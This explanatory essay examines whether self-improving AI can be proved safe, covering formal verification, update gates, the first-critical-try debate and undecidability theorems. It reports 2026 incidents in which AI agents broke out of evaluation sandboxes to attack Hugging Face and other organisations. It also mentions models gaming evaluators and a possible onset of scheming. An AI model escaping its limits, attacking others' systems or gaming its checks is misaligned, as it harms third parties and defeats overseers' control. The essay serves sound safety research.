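# Provable Safety for Self-Improving AI and the Problem of Formally Specifying Its Environment

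## What it means to prove a self-improving system safe

A self-improving system is an AI system that changes its own code, weights or tools, or that designs its own replacement. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds to its input. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and people have worried since then that a long enough chain of such improvements could produce a very harmful system that nobody can stop. Mathematical proof looks like an attractive precaution. Engineers already use it to show that railway signals cannot send two trains onto the same stretch of track. If somebody could similarly prove before release that a self-improving AI will stay safe, its later capabilities would matter much less. Earlier writers called such an AI "provably friendly".

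An ordinary proof applies to one fixed program. If someone changes a line of code, the theorem still holds for the old version but proves nothing about the new one. Companies that verify their software therefore write a new proof for each release. They can do this because people write the releases and can delay one until its proof is ready, whereas a self-improving system writes its own. A proof about the current system covers its successor, the result of one self-modification, only if it also covers that modification. To keep covering the system as it runs, the proof must cover every later modification too.

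### System, environment, property

The discipline that supplies such proofs is formal verification. It starts from three inputs, all in a language precise enough for a computer to work through:

- a system model, S, which describes the program or machine in question;
- an environment model, E, which describes everything outside the system that the proof relies on;
- a property, Φ (the Greek letter phi), which for present purposes is the safety specification, the formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable.

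A verification tool takes the three and looks for an answer to one question: does S satisfy Φ in E? If the answer is yes, the output is a proof. If it is no, the output is a counterexample, a particular run of the system, step by step, that ends with Φ broken. On hard problems the tool may run out of time and return neither. What a proof establishes always has this shape:

*for every behaviour that E allows, S satisfies Φ.*

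Proof is attractive because it covers every case that E allows, but most of the difficulty comes from that restriction to what E allows. S and E are descriptions that someone wrote, so the theorem guarantees Φ only if the real system matches S and its surroundings do nothing that E leaves out.

### A water tank

A water tank can serve as a small example that includes all the parts. It has straight sides and a floor of one square metre, so ten litres of water raise the level by one centimetre.

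The environment model E is a pipe that delivers between 0 and 30 litres a minute into the tank, in any pattern. With the pump off, the level rises by 0 to 3 cm a minute. The system S is a pump and a controller. When on, the pump removes 50 litres a minute, which would lower the level by 5 cm a minute with no inflow. The controller measures the level every two minutes. If the level is 60 cm or more, it runs the pump for the next two minutes; otherwise it leaves the pump off. The property Φ is that the level stays between 20 cm, where the pump would start to draw air, and 100 cm, where the tank overflows.

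To prove Φ, it is enough to show that Φ is an invariant, meaning that if it holds at one reading, it holds until the next. So suppose a reading h lies between 20 and 100.

- If h is 60 or more, the pump runs. Water leaves at 5 cm a minute and arrives at 3 at most, so the level falls the whole time, by between 4 and 10 cm. It cannot go above 100, and it cannot go below 60 − 10 = 50.
- If h is below 60, the pump is off. The level rises by between 0 and 6 cm. It cannot go below 20, and it stays under 66.

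Either way, the level stays between 20 and 100 for the whole two minutes, and the same argument applies after every later reading. So if the level starts within the limits, it never leaves them. We can prove this without listing the ways water might enter the tank.

If a cloudburst sends 60 litres a minute down the pipe, the controller starts the pump at 60 cm, but the level keeps rising by 1 cm a minute. Forty minutes later it reaches 100 cm, and the water then overflows. The controller has run its program correctly and the proof is still valid, but the theorem does not apply because the inflow exceeded the bound in E.

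An inflow of 40 litres a minute would also have exceeded the bound, but the tank would have been safe because the pump still removes water faster than it arrives. The theorem as stated does not guarantee this. To guarantee it, an engineer has to widen E and prove the result again, which is possible for any bound up to 50 litres a minute. No proof exists for a higher bound, because no rule for switching this pump will hold the level if the inflow can exceed the pump's capacity indefinitely.

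Self-modification can break the guarantee even if the weather does not change. Suppose the controller can rewrite its own rule and raises the switching level from 60 cm to 97 cm to run the pump less. At a reading of 96 cm the pump stays off, two minutes of full inflow add 6 cm, and the tank overflows. The remedy is to prove safety for a range of switching levels. Let c be the switching level in centimetres. The pump can lower the water by 10 cm between readings, so c − 10 must be at least 20, and the inflow can raise it by 6 cm, so c + 6 must be at most 100. Every switching level from 30 to 94 cm is therefore safe, and the controller can change the level within that range any number of times. The theorem does not cover a rewrite that also lengthens the sampling interval to ten minutes, because the pump could then drain the tank from 60 cm to 10 cm, below the 20 cm minimum.

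### Soundness and completeness

The range from 30 to 94 can serve as an update gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification before it takes effect. Computer scientists call such a procedure sound if it never approves anything that lacks the required property, and complete if it approves everything that has it. For controllers that differ only in their switching level, the gate "accept if c lies between 30 and 94" is both sound and complete. A gate that accepts only levels from 50 to 70 is sound but incomplete, since it rejects a safe controller that switches at 80. A gate that tests each new controller for a day and accepts it if the floor stays dry is unsound, because an unsafe controller could pass if the weather was dry that day.

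Safety depends on soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own. A gate that rejects every change is sound, but the system behind it never improves. The interesting gates are sound and still let useful changes through. The best-known attempt to build a system around such a gate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful.

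### What a proof rests on

Long proofs contain mistakes, so verification engineers use a proof checker instead of relying on human readers. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. Checking a proof this way takes no ingenuity, though finding it may take a great deal, and a checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. If the checker is correct, it will reject any bad proof, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if that is an AI system of doubtful reliability.

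The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the real system: the assumptions, the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the hardware that executes them. In the tank example, if the float that measures the level sticks at 55 cm, the pump never starts and the tank overflows, even though the program has no fault. If the tank has an inspection hatch at 80 cm that somebody left off the drawing, a level of 90 cm satisfies Φ but floods the floor. The specification is then wrong, and a more careful proof would not help, because the theorem is about the limits the engineer wrote down.

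The tank is also an easy case because a few numbers describe S, E and Φ completely. A car's automatic emergency brake is harder. Its system model has to include a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images, and its environment model has to include the pedestrians, but no one can define "pedestrian" exactly in terms of pixels. Engineers can at least state Φ for the whole car as a minimum distance from any obstacle, whereas for a general-purpose AI system even Φ is hard to write down.

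### Proof against test

Most of what people know about the safety of present AI systems comes from tests, which provide a different kind of evidence from a proof. In a week-long test of the tank, the controller takes 5,040 readings. If all goes well, the engineer learns that the controller copes with that particular week of inflow. Even if the pipe could only be fully open or fully shut in each two-minute interval, a single day would allow 2 to the power 720 different patterns, a number with 217 digits. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of these patterns, whereas the proof covers them all in two short cases. The number of possible inputs is far larger for learned systems. A camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 shades in each of three colours, can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different forms.

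A test has the advantage of using the actual tank, float and weather, so it can reveal features of the world that nobody thought to model. A test during a week with a cloudburst would have exposed the false bound on the inflow, which further reasoning from the model could not have done. However, a test covers only the cases that somebody ran, while a proof covers every case in the model but none outside it.

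### Three kinds of self-improvement

How much a proof would have to cover depends on what the system changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights of the underlying model and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. In this notation, self-improvement is an operator that takes the agent's history and signals it generated by running, and returns a lasting change to either θ or Σ.

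**Weight updates** change θ. The program that runs the network may stay the same while the network's behaviour changes on every input. The counterpart of the tank's range from 30 to 94 would be a description of all the weight settings that satisfy Φ, and nobody has one for a large language model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives results from a test that the company, which makes the Claude models, runs on each release. These are the paper's closest figures on how far systems can manage such updates themselves. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Speeding up training code towards a goal that people set falls well short of a model retraining itself unaided.

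**Edits to code or tools** change Σ. As Ren and colleagues point out, they are usually faster than weight updates and easier to undo. But they complicate a proof, because a new tool lets the system act on things it could not touch before, such as a second valve on the tank, and the old environment model may not include them. The control logic in Σ can also include the system's own safety constraints, so those can be edited too. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still direct and review much of that work, and the figure covers the company's codebase in general. Research prototypes such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to pure self-improvement, because they edit their own agent code and test the results.

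**Design of a replacement** can change the most. The successor may share neither weights nor code with its designer, in which case only Φ and perhaps parts of E carry over, and nothing proved about the old system's internals does. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by September 2026 the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed at least one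 human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

All these figures come from the laboratories themselves, which have an interest in them. The one substantial outside check was by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, which Anthropic invited to examine internal data and interview staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This pace matters for proof because a theorem about one version is useful only until the next version arrives. In a reply that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can verify little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the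 evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

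## Whether "right on the first attempt" is a coherent goal

The idea that people should get a self-improving system provably right before it runs is about twenty years old, and much of its history runs through Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and used the name "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals are good and stay good as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post of January 2005, divided the task into four problems:

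1. find a class of invariants that a self-improving system could provably stay within;
2. given such an invariant, build a system that proves it will follow it;
3. find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant;
4. intend something good.

Mathematics is no help with the last of these. Even the proof in the second might show only that the system is stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent.

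Yudkowsky wanted proof because he was thinking about very long chains of changes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post of December 2008, he asked for a guarantee that would survive a billion successive self-modifications. Suppose each modification independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the system's goals. Out of a billion modifications, about a thousand will then do so. To hold the total risk to 1%, each modification can carry a risk of no more than about one in a hundred billion, and no practical test could measure a rate that low. Proof changes the sum because the risks stop being independent. If the axioms are consistent and the proof checker works, all billion proofs are good, so people run the risk of a faulty axiom or checker once and not a billion times. (Hardware faults are an exception, since a stray error can strike any single check, but repeating each check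 on several machines makes that unlikely to matter.)

He had made the same point in a September 2005 comment, writing that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* later reprinted the comment, along with a 2008 passage in which he asked for "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" and wrote that he could see no other way to aim precisely enough at a Friendly AI.

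Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote that piece in 2013 to warn readers against taking "provably" too literally. His main examples came from cryptography, where "provably secure" was already a selling point. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor large numbers. The proof assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. It also didn't cover attackers who trick the user into decrypting a message of their choice, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that such an attacker could break the system much more easily. In another case, a team published a new digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof, and two years later another team easily broke the scheme because the proof contained an error.

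Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be completely sure that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of mistakes. His summary for Friendly AI was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and he added that without a proof it definitely would not. The second claim is much stronger than the first, and he gave little argument for it.

### Four things the goal could mean

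People who ask for a system that is provably right the first time may mean any of four things, only three of which make sense.

They may want certainty that the actual system will do no serious harm once it runs. No proof can provide this, because some of its premises describe physical things. In the water tank example, the premise that at most 30 litres a minute arrive is a claim about a pipe. An engineer could derive it from a model of rainfall upstream, but then the rainfall model becomes a premise, and eventually the chain ends in something that people measured or assumed. The goal is incoherent because it requires a proof to supply certainty that its premises lack.

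A system can still turn out to be safe the first time. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro distinguish a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI) happens to turn out safe from one where humanity has extremely high confidence that it will. They want extremely high confidence, which is a reasonable goal but is less than certainty.

A more careful engineer may want certainty conditional on stated assumptions. This goal is coherent, and the proof about the tank achieves it. Such a proof is useful because it turns a vague worry about the whole system into a list of assumptions that people can examine one at a time and sometimes monitor, for instance with a flow meter on the pipe.

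Regulators usually want a bounded probability of failure, such as less than one in a million over the system's lifetime. This goal is also coherent, but a bound on the real probability of failure has to include the chance that the model's assumptions are false. A theorem that failure is this unlikely *within the model* doesn't account for that chance.

Finally, the goal Yudkowsky had in mind for most of the 2000s was to prove only that the system's goals survive self-modification. The property Φ then concerns the system's internals, not its effects. Inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have shown that it would win, but could have shown that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Such a proof needs a much smaller environment model, because a computer chip behaves almost deterministically, unlike the world outside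 it.

But such a proof does not show whether the goals are any good. A tank controller that provably never changes its switching level from 97 cm will flood the floor for as long as it runs. Yudkowsky's 2008 post describes the same danger on a larger scale, in which an AI improves itself haphazardly while its values drift, becomes clever enough to guarantee its later modifications, and then keeps the drifted values forever. There are also logical obstacles to a system proving things about its own successors, but they make the goal hard to reach, not incoherent.

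### The chance that the argument is wrong

A bounded probability is the version that matters most to anyone deciding whether to switch a system on, and there is a simple way to see how much a proof contributes to it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific reports that give a very low probability for some catastrophe. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. What people need is P(X), and the two are related by

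*P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).*

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand as well. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

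For a powerful self-improving system, one in a thousand seems generous for the chance of disaster once the argument for its safety has failed. With one in ten instead, and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives

*P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,*

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred thousand times the claimed figure. A perfect formal proof, which would replace the one in a billion with zero, makes no visible difference to the answer. Ord and colleagues used a world population of 6.5 billion, and on that figure a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone corresponds to 650,000 expected deaths.

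The formula also explains why two people can check the same theorem with equal care and end up with different levels of worry. Someone who thinks advanced AI is disastrous by default will put the chance of disaster given a flawed argument near one, not at one in ten, and so get an overall chance of disaster of about one in a thousand. The two people disagree about what the system would do if the theorem did not apply to it, which the theorem cannot settle.

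One in a thousand may be too low a guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and papers are retracted only for serious and visible errors. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about thirty steps. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere is 0.3%. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers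 noticed the gap and repaired it.

In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collected cases of published mistakes and found that flawed proofs are common but the theorems usually turn out to be true anyway. One editor of a review journal estimated that most of the new results he saw were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong. The evidence is anecdotal, as Gwern admits. If it holds, a flawed proof is less alarming than it sounds, at least in pure mathematics. Mathematicians choose which theorems to attempt using intuition trained on thousands of earlier results, whereas nobody has a comparable record of guessing correctly about self-improving machines.

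A proof checker removes most calculation errors, but an argument can also fail in other ways. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of some flaw is about three in a thousand, and flawless checking of the calculations reduces it to about two. The remaining risk comes from the theory and the model, and physicists have made mistakes in both. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

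As a remedy, they recommend using more than one argument. For black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a later study argued that any black hole would evaporate at once; that if it did not, it would also be unable to shed its electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to; and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars still implied that it would grow too slowly to matter. In the AI example, a second argument with its own one in a thousand chance of a flaw lowers the total from one in ten thousand to about one in ten million, provided that the two arguments fail independently and the one in ten stays the same. Independence is hard to achieve, because a proof and a simulation that use the same environment model will both give misleading results if that model is wrong.

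### The argument from a single try

By the 2020s the demand for proof had faded somewhat, and the argument had moved to how many attempts there would be to make AI safe. That idea had already come up in a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, replied that he was more worried that this whole framework might be "completely off".

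In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the idea its current name, the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system runs with enough capability that a failure could not be undone. He did not think the problem was impossible in principle, and wrote that with unlimited retries people would work out how to build a safe superintelligence within a century or so. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe the same problem as a gap between the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and the time when it could. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

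As an argument for proof, it goes like this:

1. Some failures of a sufficiently capable system are irreversible.
2. Every earlier trial differs from the first critical one in a way that matters.
3. So developers must establish safety beforehand.
4. Only proof can do that.

Critics have focused on gradual progress. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, argued that people will have more than one shot if AI improves continuously, whether slowly or fairly fast. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question why anyone should expect a sharp line between before and after. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle of the wide range between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world, because nobody could easily switch it off, yet it could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through that range too, and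 that developers will be able to spot and correct problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes.

Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that this confuses two questions. If astronomers detect a killer asteroid late, humanity gets only one chance to deflect it, because the consequences of a miss would be global and final. This is true even though everything people know about spacecraft is relevant, and even if the asteroid holds no surprises. Harms is right on this narrow point. Slow progress gives people more practice before the critical try but doesn't give them a second one, so the first premise survives.

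The second premise is different, because practice is more useful the more closely it resembles the real thing. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the resemblance could be close. Each generation of AI needs only to build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, so nobody has to align a vastly superior system in one step. For example, agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take an expert a year might train agents that do so on two-year tasks, perhaps by combining the judgments of many copies. The labor available for oversight then grows along with the capability that needs overseeing.

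Commenters on the essay objected that it assumes the hard part, a trustworthy system to start from, and that today's models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour. Even from a trustworthy start, if each of a hundred generations passes on its good behaviour with 99.9% reliability, the whole chain holds about 90% of the time; at 99%, it holds about 37% of the time. These figures assume that no generation repairs an earlier one's faults, whereas the essay predicts that partly aligned systems will build better aligned ones. If that is right, the chain is much safer than these figures imply, but nobody has yet run one long enough to find out.

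*Contra Collier on IABIED* adds a reason why small steps might still mislead. An AI that plainly cannot take over the world gains nothing by scheming to, and may behave well for that reason alone. The first system that could gain from scheming might then be the first to try it, even if it is only slightly more capable than the last. Danger can therefore rise suddenly while capability rises gradually, just as the water in the tank rises a few centimetres at a time but doesn't reach the floor outside until the level passes 100.

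This sort of reasoning looks unfalsifiable to Barnett and colleagues. They say that if friendly behaviour now is no evidence of friendliness later, one could equally suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. The three are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, whose work their critics say will help to destroy the world. Their objection still deserves an answer on its merits.

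This objection is strong against the book's near-certainty that disaster will follow. It is weaker against the second premise, which is about how far evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones. Data from weak systems cannot settle that question for either side, because the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 covers only systems that could not have taken over. The comparison with the colleague works because people have long experience of colleagues, including ones who had every opportunity to do harm.

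Developments since 2022 somewhat favor the gradualists. Capability has risen fast, but without the sudden leap that Yudkowsky expected to expose many problems at once. Developers now train models on many short tasks whose results they can check, much as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, and the models have become useful research assistants well before they could replace researchers. This doesn't refute a claim about "sufficiently powerful" systems, partly because the claim never included a threshold. Without one, nobody can tell which release will be the critical try, or how much safety work weaker systems could finish before it. The second premise is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how large the relevant difference is.

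If it is large, the third step follows, in the sense that anyone who means to run the system first needs good grounds for confidence. (They could also decline to run it, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.) The fourth step does not follow. The earlier premises restrict when the evidence must arrive and require it to apply to untried conditions, but they do not require it to be a proof. Engineers deflecting an asteroid, for example, would rely on well-tested physics, a generous margin of error and, if possible, a second spacecraft, rather than a theorem about the outcome.

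Yudkowsky did not take this step in 2022 either. He said that he was not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty, and that he would accept a sufficiently useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The idea that only proof is sufficient is closer to his view in 2008 and to the second half of Muehlhauser's summary. *Provably safe systems* gives the best reason for favouring proof, which is that a system cannot prove a falsehood however intelligent it becomes, and a proof checker will catch it if it tries. This is a good reason to use proofs, especially against a system that may be trying to deceive its makers, but it does not show that all other kinds of evidence are worthless.

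The claim that only proof can establish safety undermines itself. A proof about the real world needs an environment model, which people build from observations made before the critical try. If nothing learned earlier carries over to that try, the model is as doubtful as any test result, and a proof that rests on it cannot establish safety. If some of it does carry over, tests and experiments can contribute as well. Proving only that the system's goals stay fixed requires modeling little of the environment, but it is not enough to establish safety.

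The first atomic bomb test was a critical try of this sort, because some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. A colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check the calculation. As Gwern quotes him, Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct but could not vouch for the formulas behind it, because nobody could have done experiments at the energies required. His colleague told him he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. A modern proof checker would have checked the arithmetic more reliably than Hamming did, but it would not have shown whether the formulas were right.

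### When the first try happens

All of this assumes a clear "before". A try is critical when the system runs with enough capability to do irreversible damage, and that may happen long before the model is released to customers, which is the point companies usually have in mind. Developers now train and evaluate their models as agents that use tools, write and run programs, and sometimes have network access. If the barriers around such a run fail, the system is acting in the world even if no one has deployed it.

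In 2026 they failed several times. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the company's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet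 curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

These incidents give some support to both sides of the argument. The failures were recoverable, and the companies noticed them, investigated and changed their practice, which is the process that Barnett and colleagues describe. But the developers had expected to discover dangerous abilities where they could do no damage, and they discovered some of them through damage to other people's systems. In verification terms, their environment model left out the rest of the internet. A proof that these agents were safe inside their test environments could have been valid, but it would not have applied to what happened. A guarantee that began at release would also have come months too late.

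OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about timing in September 2026, when it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. A safety case can include a formal proof alongside test results, limits on what the system can reach and plans for shutting it down, so it suits the goal of a bounded probability better than a proof alone. It is harder to write before training, because the system does not exist yet. Halfway through a run, developers at least have a model to examine, though further training will change it.

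## What undecidability theorems rule out

Mathematicians proved long ago that computers cannot answer certain questions about computer programs. Some researchers believe these theorems mean that no safety case for a very capable AI could include a useful proof. Others accept the theorems but dispute that conclusion.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists.

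The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program will halt on that input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, called H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H's answer is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise.

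In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that almost every question about what programs do is also undecidable. His theorem covers any property that depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never outputs the launch code" is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than a hundred lines", because that concerns the program's text, and a computer can count the lines.

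Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program ever outputs the launch code. For any program, one could write a second that runs the first with its output suppressed and then outputs the code. The second program outputs the code exactly when the first halts, so the tool would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such tool can exist.

An update gate that was both sound and complete for safety would decide a property of this kind, so no gate can be both for all programs.

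### A candidate that defeats every gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) worked out what undecidability means for systems that propose changes to themselves. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but they have written its three main theorems in Lean, a language with a proof checker.

They treat each agent as a program and give it a score, J. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0; otherwise it scores 0. A candidate q is an improvement on the current agent p if J(q) is greater than J(p). The gate V takes the texts of p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Their first theorem is that no gate is both, and the proof builds a candidate that any given gate gets wrong:

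1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
3. V always finishes, so q always finishes too.
4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is unsound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete.

Step 2 requires q to use its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that this is possible. For any computable way f of turning one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Here f(e) is the program "run V on (p, e) and do the opposite", and q is the e that the theorem supplies. Short programs that print their own source code are a simpler case.

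The argument works for any score J that depends only on behaviour and can take two values, one better than the other, so J could also be "causes no harm". Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed p, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit example of what goes wrong, and it resembles models developers already see, which learn to satisfy their evaluator instead of doing the task.

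Finding one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one is a weaker requirement than judging every candidate, but Moser and colleagues show that no searcher can be guaranteed to meet it, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Let the first proposal be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not, and let every other proposal be a copy of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, its pick is not an improvement. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, and the searcher has missed it by returning either nothing or a copy of p.

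Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the right answer at least two times in three on every input. If it tosses ten coins, for example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. An ordinary computer can run the gate on every sequence and take the majority answer. The result is a gate that is always right and uses no coins, which the first theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

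### What a time limit restores

The guarantee is possible again if the gate has to check only a limited number of steps. Suppose a candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and suppose the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each are also fixed. A gate can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that scores higher than the current system, or report that none does. This gate always finishes, never accepts a candidate that scores no better, and always returns a better one if the proposals include one. The program q is no longer a problem because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

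This gate is reliable for the time-limited score, but people care about the true one. Moser and colleagues show that the two can move in opposite directions. In their construction, each new version becomes fast on one more task and loses the ability to do another. With six tasks it goes like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
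| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and by the end the system fails at half of what it could originally do. No version refers to the gate or tries to fool it. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast a system could decline if it adapted to the schedule of those checks.

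### Larger conclusions

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021). They apply the launch-code argument to harm, describing a program that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then performs an operation that harms people. The outer program does harm only if the inner one halts, so no procedure can tell in general whether a program will harm people. To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful operation available. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

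The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* publicized the result. Alfonseca and colleagues' own claims are more careful than that title. They note that Turing's theorem does not make every program unpredictable, and they expect practical containment to have an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016; published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017). He argues that nobody can completely verify a proof, a program or the behaviour of an intelligent agent, partly because every verifier would need another to verify it. In *On Controllability of AI* (workshop paper, 2020), he concludes that people can have only probabilistic confidence in any of these. That is true of any real system, but it does not rule out bounding the probability of failure.

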